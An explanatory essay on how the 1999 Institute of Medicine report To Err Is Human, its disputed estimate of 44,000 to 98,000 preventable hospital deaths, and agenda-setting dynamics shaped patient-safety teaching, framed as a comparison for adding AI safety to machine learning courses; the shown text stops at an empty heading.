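# To Err Is Human and the Teaching of Patient Safety: How a 1999 Report Reached Medical Schools, and What It Suggests for Machine Learning Courses

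## What the report said and who decides what doctors are taught

*To Err Is Human: Building a Safer Health System* is a report on medical errors in the United States and how to reduce them. It is best known for its estimate that preventable errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. The Institute of Medicine, a private nonprofit that advised on health policy under the congressional charter of the National Academy of Sciences, published it. The Institute could make recommendations but had no authority over hospitals, doctors or medical schools. It released the report on November 29, 1999, earlier than planned, because the text had leaked, according to *An Overview of To Err is Human* (2008), a chapter in a handbook for nurses from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality.

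The bound edition of the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* is dated 2000. Its executive summary explains that the Committee on the Quality of Health Care in America was formed in June 1998 to find a strategy for a marked improvement in quality over ten years. The committee's first report covered safety, which was one part of that task. William Richardson, president of the W.K. Kellogg Foundation, chaired the 19 members. They included Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who had worked on the New York study behind the higher death figure, and Donald Berwick, who ran the Institute for Healthcare Improvement in Boston. One member came from Delta Air Lines and another from General Electric. Two department chairs at Mount Sinai and an associate dean at the University of California at Irvine gave medical education some representation, but no member's listed post was at a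 body that accredits medical schools.

In *Five Years After To Err Is Human*, Leape and Berwick wrote that before the report, people in care systems understood little about patient safety and discussed it even less. They were judging the effect of their own committee's work, so the remark deserves some caution.

### Errors and adverse events

The committee defined errors separately from injuries. An error is a failure to carry out a planned action as intended, or the use of a plan that was wrong for its purpose. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, had called these errors of execution and errors of planning. An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's underlying condition. The committee called an adverse event preventable if it resulted from an error.

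Many errors cause no injury, and patients can be injured without any error. To Err Is Human gives the example of a patient who has surgery, develops pneumonia afterwards and dies, which is an adverse event. If reviewers find that staff washed their hands poorly or did not clean the instruments properly, the event was preventable and resulted from an error of execution. If they find no error, the patient is presumed to have had a difficult operation and recovery, and the event was not preventable. Reviewers judge whether a death was preventable only afterwards, which is part of the reason the death estimate was disputed.

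In the chapter reviewing the research, the Institute of Medicine committee gave a second example. A patient with no history of allergy who reacts badly to an antibiotic has suffered an adverse event without an error. But if the patient's allergy was on record and the doctor prescribed the antibiotic without checking the record, there was an error.

A negligent adverse event is a preventable one in which care also fell below the legal standard, the care reasonably expected of an average qualified physician. Reviewers in the New York study attributed 58 percent of adverse events to error and 27.6 percent to negligence. About half of the injuries the committee called preventable would therefore not have met the legal test for negligence. This mattered because the committee wanted to discuss errors without focusing mainly on who was to blame.

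### Nine recommendations, none of them for medical schools

The committee wrote that it would be irresponsible to expect less than a 50 percent reduction in errors over five years. This was a bold target, because hardly anyone had counted errors. The two large hospital studies behind the death estimate had counted injuries, and the committee conceded that nobody yet had a complete picture of how often errors occur. *What is an error?* (2000), a literature review, similarly found that only a few studies had measured errors, and that researchers had defined them as failed processes, with no link to subsequent harm. The body that would track progress toward the 50 percent goal did not yet exist, and the committee was asking Congress to create it.

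The report made nine numbered recommendations and set out a strategy with four tiers: national leadership and research; the reporting and study of errors; higher standards from overseers, purchasers and professional groups; and safety systems inside hospitals and other places of care. The committee called the last tier the ultimate target of all the recommendations. Outside pressure was meant to make errors costly enough for organizations to act.

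| Tier | Number | Addressee | What the committee wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership and knowledge | 4.1 | Congress | A Center for Patient Safety inside the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, with $30 to $35 million a year at first |
| Learning from errors | 5.1 | Congress, working through the states | Mandatory reporting of adverse events that cause death or serious harm |
| | 5.2 | The proposed Center | Support for voluntary reporting |
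| | 6.1 | Congress | Legal protection for safety data that providers collect in order to improve |
| Standards and expectations | 7.1 | Regulators, accreditors and purchasers of health care | Safety programs in health care organizations, as a requirement and as a condition of favor |
| | 7.2 | Licensing bodies and professional societies | Periodic relicensing of practitioners; a permanent safety committee in each society |
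| | 7.3 | Food and Drug Administration | Safer drug names, labels and packaging |
| Safety systems in care | 8.1 | Health care organizations and their professionals | Safety programs with non-punitive reporting and team training |
| | 8.2 | Health care organizations | Proven medication safety practices |

None of the nine recommendations is addressed to medical schools or to the Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME), which accredits MD programs. Recommendation 7.2 comes closest. It lists five jobs for each professional society's safety committee, the first of which is to "develop a curriculum on patient safety" and "encourage its adoption into training and certification requirements". A professional society, such as the American College of Cardiology, can write a model course and lobby for it, but it cannot require medical schools to teach it.

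To Err Is Human was more direct about teaching outside its numbered list. In the chapter on standards, under professional societies, the Institute of Medicine committee wrote that colleges of medicine, nursing and pharmacy should build more instruction on patient safety into their curricula. This paragraph is easy to overlook because it is unnumbered, and it doesn't commit anyone in particular to act. The committee added that many people believed exposure should begin early in training. It listed what a teacher would have to cover, including teamwork, the measurement of quality, how to talk with patients about errors, and some systems theory, psychology and statistics. It thought that crew resource management, the communication training that airlines give cockpit crews, might carry over. The obstacle it named was the pressure on clinical programs to fit in an ever wider range of topics. Much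 of this discussion drew on a one-day workshop that the Institute held on September 9, 1999, less than three months before the report's release, with 14 people from medicine, nursing and pharmacy.

In its chapter on hospitals, the Institute of Medicine committee explained that Recommendation 8.1 covered team training for emergency departments, intensive care units and operating rooms, including simulation for both trainees and experienced staff. Residents and students on the wards might benefit, but hospitals were responsible for providing the training.

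The committee recommended that accreditors of health care organizations require safety programs and, after a reasonable period, treat them as a minimum standard (Recommendation 7.1). The Joint Commission on Accreditation of Healthcare Organizations, the main hospital accreditor, covered about 85 percent of hospitals, and 44 states accepted its evaluation, wholly or in part, when they licensed a hospital. The committee proposed nothing comparable for the education of doctors.

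The reasons it did not are a matter of inference. One likely reason is the committee's view of what causes errors. In a Louis Harris poll for the National Patient Safety Foundation, 69 percent of respondents rated better training of health professionals as a very effective way to prevent mistakes. The committee cited that result as a sign that most people blame individual providers when the trouble lies in how a complicated system delivers care. A committee with that view would put hospital design ahead of lectures. The deadline may also have mattered. A student who entered medical school in 2000 would spend four years there and at least three in residency, so even a perfect course could have done almost nothing to meet a goal due in 2004 or 2005.

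### From medical school to board certification

American doctors usually begin medical school after a first university degree. The course lasts four years, and students spend much of the later part in clerkships, supervised periods of work in hospital departments such as surgery or pediatrics. Graduates then enter residency, paid training in a specialty that lasts from three to about seven years, depending on the field. They need a state license to practice independently, and most also become certified by a specialty board. Different bodies govern these stages, with very different powers.

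The Liaison Committee on Medical Education (LCME) accredits medical schools and sets standards for their teaching, including clerkships. The Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC) and the American Medical Association jointly sponsor it. If a school loses accreditation, its students lose the ordinary route to residency and a license, so schools have to meet the LCME's standards. Those standards tend to be broad, though, and the faculty decides which courses to run and how many hours each topic gets. Schools that award the osteopathic degree, the DO, have a separate accreditor.

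The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) does the same job for residency. It too can compel programs to comply, because Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, ties its payments for resident training to accreditation. In 1999 the ACGME adopted six core competencies that every resident should master. According to American Medical News (2010), the newspaper of the American Medical Association, two of them, "practice-based learning and improvement" and "systems-based practice", amount in practice to quality improvement and patient safety. *To Err Is Human* came out in the last weeks of that year, so the ACGME was very probably acting on its own, and not every later requirement can be traced to the report.

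The licensing examination influences students more than schools. Candidates for the MD take the United States Medical Licensing Examination in three steps, normally two during medical school and the last during residency. The National Board of Medical Examiners and the Federation of State Medical Boards, which run the exam, cannot order a school to teach anything. But nobody on this route gets a license without passing, so students will study the topics it covers whether or not their lecturers teach them.

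State boards issue the licenses, and their practices vary widely. The Institute of Medicine committee noted that in 1998 the rate of serious disciplinary action ranged from 0.85 per 1,000 physicians in Louisiana to 15.40 in Alaska. Once licensed, doctors did not have to pass any further test of competence, which is why the other half of Recommendation 7.2 was about periodic re-examination. Certification by one of the 24 specialty boards was voluntary, and the boards did not assess practical skills at the time. In specialties that required renewal, certification lapsed after seven to ten years.

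The AAMC, the medical schools' own association, is not part of this chain of permissions. It works by publishing guidance and holding meetings. In 2009 it invited schools to a conference on putting quality and safety into the curriculum, and 43 sent representatives, according to American Medical News. Schools faced no penalty for not attending. The AAMC's advice still carries more weight than an outside body's, partly because it co-sponsors the LCME. The Institute of Medicine committee named both the AAMC and the ACGME as examples of "high leverage" groups and urged them to promote awareness of patient safety. It did not include the LCME among its examples.

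*To Err Is Human*, released in late 1999, addressed very few recommendations by name to the bodies with power over American medical training. Ten years later the Lucian Leape Institute, part of the National Patient Safety Foundation, concluded that medical schools were still not adequately teaching students what safe care requires (National Patient Safety Foundation, *New Lucian Leape Institute Report Finds That U.S. Medical Schools Fall Short*, 2010). American Medical News reported that neither the LCME nor the ACGME responded directly. The Foundation was campaigning for better teaching, which gave it a reason to find fault with the schools, but a decade is a long time for teaching to remain inadequate on a problem that causes tens of thousands of deaths.

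In medicine, the process began with an estimate of deaths that many physicians did not believe. How did that estimate become part of what medical students are taught, and how long did it take? Machine learning faces a similar problem, because some researchers want AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, in the courses that every student takes.

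## How the estimate of 44,000 to 98,000 deaths was made and disputed

The Institute of Medicine committee estimated the deaths by applying rates of injury from two existing reviews of hospital records to the 33.6 million admissions to American hospitals in 1997. Records from Utah and Colorado gave the lower total of 44,000, and records from New York gave the higher total of 98,000.

### The New York records

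The New York review was the Harvard Medical Practice Study. The team wanted to inform a debate about malpractice lawsuits in which both sides had strong views but few figures. The New York Department of Health and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, paid for the work. The team published its results in February 1991, but they drew far less public attention than the report that reused them eight years later.

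Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991), in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, sampled the records of the 2,671,863 patients discharged from New York's acute care hospitals in 1984, excluding psychiatric patients and federal hospitals. They chose 51 hospitals at random and then 31,429 records. They took extra records from risky specialties that treat few patients, such as neurosurgery, and weighted the results to correct for this. They were able to review 30,195 of the records, or 96 percent.

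Nurses and medical-records analysts first checked each record against 18 warning signs, including death, an unplanned return to the operating room, a transfer to special care, a fever around the time of discharge, an unusually long stay, and letters in the file that pointed to a lawsuit. Records with at least one sign went forward for further review, and 7,817 did, about a quarter. Supervisors screened 1 percent of all the records again, and by their standard the first screening had a sensitivity of 89 percent.

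Two physicians then read each flagged record independently. Almost all the physicians were board-certified internists or surgeons, and the Harvard team had trained them for the task. Each used a scale that ran up to 6 to score their confidence that medical care had caused an injury. An injury counted as an adverse event if the two scores averaged 4 or more and it had prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge. The physicians also rated the disability and judged whether the care had been negligent. If they disagreed about whether there was an adverse event, a supervising physician from Boston reviewed the record and decided.

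The physicians reviewed 7,743 records and identified 1,278 adverse events, but the team used only 1,133 of them to calculate rates. It counted every injury that staff discovered during the sampled 1984 stay, including those caused by earlier care, and left out injuries that the stay caused but that were discovered only later. The injuries from earlier care were meant to substitute for those later discoveries, which no reviewer could count fully from a hospital record.

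After weighting, Brennan and colleagues estimated that adverse events occurred in 3.7 percent of admissions, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.2 to 4.2. More than half of the injured patients recovered within a month, but 2.6 percent suffered permanent total disability and 13.6 percent died. Across the state, they estimated 98,609 adverse events and 13,451 deaths "at least in part" due to them. The similarity between the state's 98,609 injuries and the national estimate of 98,000 deaths is a coincidence. The share of injuries that physicians attributed to negligence rose with severity, from 22 percent of the mildest injuries to 51 percent of the deaths.

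The committee took its remaining number, the 58 percent of injuries due to error, from the team's companion paper, *The Nature of Adverse Events in Hospitalized Patients* (Leape, Brennan and colleagues, 1991). For that paper, the same reviewers judged, by their own criteria, whether a reasonably avoidable mistake in performance or thought could have caused each adverse event. The team acknowledged that it often could not tell from the records why something had gone wrong. A doctor who missed an ectopic pregnancy, for instance, might never have thought of it, or might have ordered a test that the hospital had no working equipment to perform.

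### Utah and Colorado

The second study applied much the same method to records from 1992. The reviewers drew about 15,000 discharges from a representative set of hospitals in the two states, according to the Institute of Medicine committee's chapter on the research. A cost analysis of the same data gives exact figures of 14,732 records from 28 hospitals, with 459 adverse events.

The rate of injury was 2.9 percent in both Utah and Colorado, not far below New York's. The reviewers attributed 29.2 percent of the injuries to negligence, also close to New York's figure, and judged 53 percent preventable. But only 6.6 percent of adverse events ended in death, less than half the New York share. About one in four negligent injuries in New York was fatal, compared with one in eleven in Utah and Colorado. The committee suggested that care had changed over the eight years, or that the states differed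 in their patients and health systems, but it could not test either idea. The lower national estimate rests on only about 30 deaths, which is 6.6 percent of the 459 adverse events before weighting.

### From two samples to a national figure

The committee multiplied the number of admissions by the share with an adverse event, the share of those events that ended in death, and the share that was preventable. It printed the results without the calculation, which the table below reconstructs from its chapter.

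| | New York, 1984 | Utah and Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions to US hospitals, 1997 | 33.6 million | 33.6 million |
| Share with an adverse event | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of those events that ended in death | 13.6% | 6.6% |
| Deaths from adverse events | about 169,000 | about 64,300 |
| Preventable share stated in the chapter | 58% | 53% |
| Preventable deaths at that share | about 98,000 | about 34,000 |
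| Figure that the committee published | 98,000 | 44,000 |
| Preventable share needed to reach it | 58% | 68% |

The figures in the New York column multiply out to the report's higher estimate of 98,000. The figures in the Colorado and Utah column, including the committee's 53 percent for the share of adverse events that were preventable, give 34,000 rather than the published 44,000. The chapter's notes to the two totals list hospital statistics and the underlying studies but give no formula.

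A likely explanation is that the committee used a later New York figure for the preventable share in the lower estimate and the earlier New York figure in the upper one. A few pages further on, the same chapter puts the New York share at 70 percent, a number from a later analysis of the data that other writers cite as 69 percent. If 69 percent of the 64,300 deaths were preventable, the total is about 44,400. It is also possible that the reviewers in Utah and Colorado judged a larger share of deaths than of injuries in general to be preventable, and that the committee had this figure but did not print it. Using each study's own share gives a range of 34,000 to 98,000, and using 70 percent for both gives 45,000 to 118,000.

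The ends of the published range are results from two different places, though readers often mistake the range for a margin of error. For New York, Brennan and colleagues gave a standard error of 1.7 percentage points on the 13.6 percent who died. Combining this with the uncertainty in the injury rate, and treating the two as independent, puts the New York estimate between roughly 70,000 and 125,000 from sampling error alone. That range does not include any uncertainty about the 58 percent.

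Harold Sox and Steven Woloshin checked the report's numbers against the studies it cited. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* (Sox and Woloshin, 2000) confirmed that adverse events occurred in 2.9 to 3.7 percent of admissions, but found less clear support for the preventable share and could not confirm the death totals from the published literature. Sox agreed with the general thrust of the report, but he told Relias Media (*Doubt cast on numbers quoted in IOM report*) that an organization that issues inflammatory numbers has "an absolute obligation to document how it got its numbers". The mismatch in the lower estimate supports his criticism.

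### Would the patients have died anyway?

The committee compared its lower estimate with the 43,458 Americans who died in motor vehicle accidents, and the comparison was probably the most quotable part of the report. Brennan and colleagues had warned in 1991 that their own total was not directly comparable, in economic terms, with road deaths, because people killed on the roads are generally younger and healthier. They wrote that many patients who died after an adverse event were already very ill, and that the reviewers had not been asked to estimate how much life each patient had lost. They described a comatose patient with metastatic lung cancer, on a ventilator, who suffered a collapsed lung when staff inserted a catheter. The patient might have lived only hours or days longer, but the reviewers still attributed the death to the injury.

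In July 2000, Clement McDonald, Michael Weiner and Siu Hui of Indiana University went beyond this caution and attacked the estimate in JAMA, the journal of the American Medical Association. *IOM error report called exaggerated, inaccurate* quotes McDonald as writing that most hospital patients have "high disease burdens and high death risks even before they enter the hospital". They objected that the committee had blamed adverse events for all the deaths without a comparison group, and they called the report "hot and shrill", as Relias Media's *Journal Reviews* noted.

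They then tried to make the missing comparison. They classed the 7,743 New York patients whose records the physicians had reviewed as a high-severity group and calculated that about 13.8 percent of such patients would be expected to die in any case. Since 13.6 percent of the adverse events had ended in death, the injured patients seemed to have died at about the normal rate for people as sick as they were, so the adverse events might have caused hardly any additional deaths. Retellings sometimes misstate the 13.6 percent figure. The Incidental Economist's *Death by Medical Error* gives it as the share of all 7,743 patients who died at least partly from an adverse event, which would be more than 1,000 people. *Institute of Medicine Report* (Anderson, 2000), a critique by the chairman of a malpractice insurer, gives the actual number in the sample as 180.

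In a reply in the same issue of JAMA, *Institute of Medicine Medical Error Figures Are Not Exaggerated*, Leape (2000) argued that the 7,743 patients were selected because something in their records, such as a fever at discharge or a readmission, might have resulted from an injury, and so were not a high-severity group. A patient who recovered smoothly from major surgery would be left out, however dangerous the operation. Death was itself one of the warning signs, so the group included every patient who died. Leape pointed out that if the team had screened for death alone, the comparison group would have had a mortality of 100 percent, and adverse events would have appeared to protect against death.

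Leape was right about the comparison. His reply also shows where the 13.8 percent probably came from. By McDonald's count, the whole sample contained 1,069 deaths, which is 13.8 percent of 7,743. A group that includes every death from 30,000 records cannot serve as a baseline. But McDonald's question was still open. Leape conceded that the New York data could not be used to calculate how many deaths would have happened without the adverse events, because the team had not recorded which of the other signs the dead patients had met. He also accepted that the count might have been inflated by hindsight bias, the tendency to see an action as the cause of an outcome once one knows the outcome was bad.

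To show that errors were more than a marginal factor in most of the deaths, Leape reviewed the case descriptions of the patients who had died through negligence. He reported that in 14 percent of the cases the patient was already severely ill and the error was enough to cause death, and that in the other 86 percent the error was a major factor. One patient with signs of an intestinal obstruction went untreated for more than 24 hours and died of sepsis when the intestine ruptured. However, the review was unpublished, and Leape had worked on the original study and sat on the committee. His statement that terminally ill patients were excluded is also hard to reconcile with the cancer patient whom Brennan and colleagues described.

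Leape added that a patient who would have died anyway is still a victim of the error that killed her. That is a fair moral point and a good reason to teach students about such cases, but it doesn't justify the comparison with car accidents.

### Physicians who disagreed

Every number in the New York study except the count of records depended on physicians' judgment, so the Harvard team tested how consistent those judgments were by having a second team review 318 flagged records at two hospitals. For 89 percent of the records, the two teams agreed on whether there was an adverse event. Because most records contained no adverse event, two teams guessing at the same rates would have agreed 73 percent of the time. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. It was 0.61 for adverse events but only 0.24 for negligence, although for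 93 percent of the records the teams agreed on whether there was negligence.

At least one team found an adverse event in 69 records, and both teams found one in 35 of those. At least one team found negligence in 25 records, and both found it in only 4 of those.

Brennan and colleagues were reassured that the teams reached similar totals, 48 adverse events against 56. Anderson answered that this was like not caring whether courts convict the innocent or the guilty so long as the number of convictions matches the crime rate. He had an interest in the matter, since his company insured doctors, and he overstated his case when he wrote that the Harvard reviewers agreed on negligence only 10 percent of the time. His analogy is still a good one, because two teams that use the same loose standard can arrive at the same wrong total. When real cases are rare, mistakes also tend to push the total up.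 For example, if 20 of 1,000 records contain a real case, reviewers who miss 5 of those but wrongly flag 1 percent of the other 980 will report about 25.

Nobody had tested how well reviewers agreed about error, the judgment that supplied the 58 percent. Brennan, whose study was the main source for the estimate, objected in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2000 that there was no evidence that physicians could make such judgments reliably. Leape wrote in his reply to McDonald that negligent deaths made up 88 percent of all deaths due to error. So most of the deaths behind the upper estimate were ones that the reviewers had called negligent, the judgment on which they agreed least. The 88 percent figure also fits poorly with Leape's argument, in the same article, that errors are rarely due to carelessness.

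Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer addressed both disputes in a 2001 JAMA study of patients who had died at seven Veterans Affairs hospitals in 1995 and 1996, excluding those receiving only comfort care. Fourteen trained internists rated how preventable each death was and estimated the chance that the patient would have lived with optimal care. They rated 22.7 percent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable and 6 percent as probably or definitely preventable, figures that Relias Media's *Patient Safety Alert* also reported. Agreement was again poor, at 0.34 for a pair of reviewers. After adjusting for the few reviewers whose ratings were far from everyone else's, Hayward and Hofer estimated that 0.5 percent of the patients who died would have lived another three months in good mental health with optimal care, or about one patient in every 10,000 admissions.

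This result gave the strongest support to doctors who thought the Institute's figure absurd, and newspapers reported that errors might cause only 5,000 to 15,000 deaths a year. But the result was based on little data. According to a critique in APSF (2001), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, only 62 of the 111 deaths in the sample had more than one review, only 29 had more than two, and the 0.5 percent depended on estimates for seven patients. The critic also suspected that the internists, who had presumably heard the national figures by then, wanted at least unconsciously to show that things were not so bad.

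Hayward and Hofer's results partly agreed with the committee's estimate. The National Center for Health Statistics counted about 776,000 deaths in American hospitals in 2000, and 6 percent of that is about 47,000, which is within the committee's range. They got a much smaller number only when they asked how long the patients would otherwise have lived.

### What the records leave out

The committee had noted that some people thought its totals too low, and Leape gave three reasons for agreeing. First, staff do not record every error and do not notice some of them; autopsies had found potentially fatal misdiagnoses in 20 to 40 percent of cases. Second, the studies covered hospitals, while more than half of surgical procedures took place elsewhere. Third, researchers who followed patients closely during their care almost always found more injuries than those who read the records later.

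Some of the evidence for the third point was strong. Leape cited an estimate of 500,000 surgical-site infections a year and a controlled study that put the excess mortality from them at 4.3 percent. Together these imply about 20,000 deaths a year from this cause alone. The study is better evidence than a reviewer's opinion because it compared infected patients with similar patients who had no infection, but it doesn't show that every such infection was preventable. In 2005, Leape and Berwick put deaths from hospital-acquired infections at more than 90,000 a year and said that most of those infections were preventable.

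The close-up studies are harder to extrapolate from. In one that the committee cited, physicians followed 815 consecutive patients on the general medical service of a university hospital. They found that 36 percent had an illness caused by their care, and that in 2 percent it probably contributed to death. Applied to 33.6 million admissions, 2 percent would be more than 670,000 deaths, almost as many as occurred in American hospitals from all causes. The study could still be right, because patients on a teaching hospital's medical ward are much sicker than the average hospital patient, who may be there for childbirth or a minor operation. Extrapolating from small samples of this kind gives very large numbers, and several people made such estimates within a few years.

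### Estimates since 2001

An Australian study modelled on the New York one found adverse events in 16.6 percent of admissions, more than four times the New York rate, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on what reviewers decide to count. *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events* (de Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues, 2008) pooled eight record reviews covering 74,485 records. The median rate of adverse events was 9.2 percent, the median preventable share was 43.5 percent, and 7.4 percent of the events were lethal. Applying the committee's method to these figures and the 33.6 million admissions gives about 99,500 preventable deaths. This is close to the upper estimate of 98,000 partly by luck, since the injury rate is much higher than New York's and the share of injuries that were fatal is much lower. The calculation also relies on the committee's assumption that fatal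 injuries are as preventable as all the others.

The largest estimates came next. In 2013 John James, a toxicologist who had lost his son after hospital treatment, combined four small studies and estimated 210,000 deaths a year, and 400,000 or more if one allowed for what records omit. In the BMJ in 2016, Martin Makary and Michael Daniel of Johns Hopkins University estimated 251,454 deaths a year and called medical error the third leading cause of death in the United States. They derived a death rate of 0.71 percent of admissions from studies published since the Institute's report and applied it to the 35.4 million admissions of 2013.

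Critics found Makary and Daniel's estimate much weaker than the Institute's. Three of the four studies behind it had found 35 deaths between them, in fewer than 4,000 admissions. One, by the inspector general of the federal health department, examined 838 hospital stays by Medicare patients, who are mostly over 65, and linked 12 deaths to adverse events. It gave no method for judging whether the events had caused the deaths. The total is also implausible, because error would have to account for more than a third of the roughly 715,000 deaths that American hospitals recorded in 2010.

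Death certificates give a much lower estimate. A 2019 study by Sunshine and colleagues, which Science-Based Medicine discussed as an answer to the Hopkins figure, counted deaths in which adverse effects of medical treatment were the underlying cause, whether or not anyone had made an error. It found about 123,600 from 1990 to 2016, or fewer than 5,000 a year. This is surely too low as a measure of error, because the doctor who fills in the certificate may not know that an error occurred, may not want to say so, and will usually name the disease as the underlying cause.

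In 2020, Benjamin Rodwin and colleagues at Yale published what is probably the best-founded estimate to date. They started from hospital deaths instead of injuries, and pooled eight studies in which reviewers had judged whether each death was preventable. The pooled share was 3.1 percent. Applying it to the 715,000 hospital deaths in 2010 gives about 22,000 preventable deaths a year, roughly 7,000 of them among patients who had been expected to live more than three months. The estimate still depends on physicians' judgments from medical records, and reviewers can disagree. But the calculation has fewer steps than the Institute's, and it can't produce more deaths than hospitals record.

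In 2023, David Bates and colleagues applied the New York approach to the records of 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. They found at least one adverse event in 23.6 percent of admissions, over six times the New York rate, largely because they counted much milder harm. The reviewers considered about 23 percent of the events preventable. Seven patients died from adverse events, and the reviewers judged only one of those deaths preventable. One death is far too few for a national estimate, since it would be compatible with a total of a few hundred or of more than 60,000.

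Recent work has focused on diagnosis, which record reviews handle badly. In 2023, David Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that misdiagnosis leads to 371,000 deaths a year in the United States across all settings, including clinics and emergency departments. They multiplied the number of cases of dangerous diseases by published rates of error and harm, so errors in those figures can compound in the total. In 2024, Andrew Auerbach and colleagues examined patients at 29 academic hospitals who had died or been moved to intensive care. Among the 1,863 who died, reviewers judged that a diagnostic error had contributed to the death in 6.6 percent. This share is not directly comparable with Rodwin's 3.1 percent, because an error can contribute to a death without being the reason for it.

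### How much weight the range can bear

The Institute's range amounts to about 6 to 13 percent of all deaths in American hospitals at the time. Studies that start from a set of hospital deaths have mostly put the preventable share at 3 to 7 percent. On this evidence, 44,000 was on the high side of reasonable and 98,000 was probably too high, at least if a preventable death means one that good care would have averted. Even 3 percent would be more than 20,000 deaths a year, so the committee's case for acting did not depend on the larger figure.

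The range was much less suited to other uses. It couldn't be used to rank medical error among the causes of death, because the official list is based on death certificates and these estimates are based on reviewers' opinions about contributing factors. It also couldn't serve as a baseline for the committee's goal of halving errors in five years. Anderson joked that one could just as well infer from the two studies that preventable deaths had fallen by 55 percent between 1984 and 1992, but the committee had no way to distinguish such a fall from the effects of studying different states and patients with different reviewers.

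Few writers mentioned these limits when they repeated the estimate. In the BMJ article *Epidemiology of medical error*, Weingart and colleagues (2000) stated without qualification, as a summary point, that medical error results in 44,000 to 98,000 unnecessary deaths each year in the United States. Five years later, Leape and Berwick acknowledged that a substantial minority of clinicians and of the public still doubted the figures, but added that few people by then doubted that preventable injuries were a serious problem.

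## How the report won attention

Doubts about the estimate did little to slow its spread. Television networks carried it on the evening of November 29, 1999, and eight days later President Clinton ordered a federal response. Specialists had known the underlying facts since 1991, so the facts alone cannot explain the reaction. A political science theory of agenda setting, the process by which governments take up some problems and not others, explains part of it.

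### Streams, windows and focusing events

John Kingdon published the theory in 1984 in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, after interviewing people who worked on health and transportation policy. He started from the "garbage can" model of decision making, in which problems, solutions and decision makers exist independently and meet more or less by chance. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) summarizes his version as three streams flowing through the political system at the same time.

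The problem stream holds the conditions that people think government should do something about. The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists often work out long before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of party control, interest groups' demands and the public mood as elected officials perceive it. A policy window is a short period when politicians are willing to listen and advocates can attach a ready proposal to a recognized problem.

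*During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) lists several ways that problems come to notice: indicators, which are statistics that track a condition; feedback from existing government programs; and focusing events. Kingdon thought that statistics were often not enough and that a problem usually needed "a little push", which could be a disaster, "a powerful symbol that catches on", or something that had happened to a policymaker personally. An estimate of deaths is an indicator, the kind of evidence that Kingdon expected to need such a push.

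Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, defined the idea more precisely in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. He wrote of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will draw. The table compares the Institute of Medicine's report with his criteria.

| Birkland's criterion | The report in November 1999 | Met? |
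|---|---|---|
| Sudden | The public had no warning, but the Institute had planned the release for months | Partly |
| Relatively rare | The Institute published reports regularly; few reached a wide audience | Partly |
| Harmful, or revealing possible harm | It injured nobody, but it revealed injuries that were still going on | Yes |
| Harm concentrated on a definable place or community | Patients died one at a time, in hospitals all over the country | Hardly |
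| Known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time | Both heard on the same evening, though specialists already knew | Yes |

The most serious obstacle to calling the report a focusing event is that its release was planned. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, notes that scholars mostly use the term for unexpected events, which the main actors cannot stage for their own advantage as they could a protest rally. The report, with its press conference and advance copies for journalists, was much more like the rally, so it was not a focusing event in the strict sense.

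It does fit Kingdon's looser sense, a symbol that catches on. His example was the CAT scanner, which became shorthand for the cost of high technology in medicine. He thought such symbols work because they capture something people already vaguely sense. Americans already sensed that medicine went wrong. In a 1997 Louis Harris poll, 42 percent of respondents said that they, or a friend or relative, had been involved in a medical mistake. The figure of 98,000 gave people a national number to connect with those experiences.

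Birkland would drop symbols from the definition, since a symbol has no particular time and place. That makes sense for someone who studies hurricanes and oil spills, but the Institute's number did become public on a particular evening. DeLeo and colleagues also concede that no clear line separates indicators from focusing events, because rapidly rising figures can put a problem on the agenda much as a disaster does. Their examples are epidemics, such as Ebola in 2014, in which the harm was growing fast. In 1999, medical errors had been harming patients for a long time, and only the publicity was new. A publication that draws sudden attention to an existing harm is better called a "focusing document."

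The label describes the report's success without explaining it. Birkland calls his theory retrodictive, meaning that researchers can judge an event's focusing power only by watching what follows. An explanation needs a comparison, and the history of the same data provides a good one.

### The same data in 1991

In *When the IOM Speaks*, Leape (2021) recalls that he and his colleagues were very disappointed by how few people reacted to the New York results in 1991. He found it ironic that physicians who attacked the numbers in 2000 had not raised their objections nine years earlier.

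A national estimate of preventable deaths existed before the report. In 1993 Leape and his colleagues put the number at more than 120,000 a year. By Leape's account, Janet Corrigan, who directed the committee's staff, updated that number at the last minute to allow for the fall in hospital admissions, and arrived at 98,000. The new figure stunned the country, although it was about a fifth smaller than the one that had been in print for six years.

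Others also noted at the time that the problem was not new. Kaplan (1999), in *Medical Mistakes Study Old News at Harvard*, reported Berwick's remark that researchers had long known how large it was. According to California Healthline's *MEDICAL ERRORS*, a New York Times editorial on December 8 said the "frightening statistics" had been known "long before last week". Saks and Landsman (2021), in *IOM and Public Disclosure of the Error Problem*, count more than two decades of research before 1999, beginning with a study in California.

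Advocates had also tried to build a movement. The American Medical Association helped sponsor a large conference on medical error in 1996 and launched the National Patient Safety Foundation the following year. A writer on the Society of Hospital Medicine (2009) blog judged that these efforts had "barely moved the needle" on public and professional attention. In 1998 a presidential commission on health care quality included a chapter on reducing errors in its final report. The commission had the president's backing and Corrigan as its executive director, but Leape writes that little action followed its recommendations apart from a patients' bill of rights.

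### What the Institute did differently

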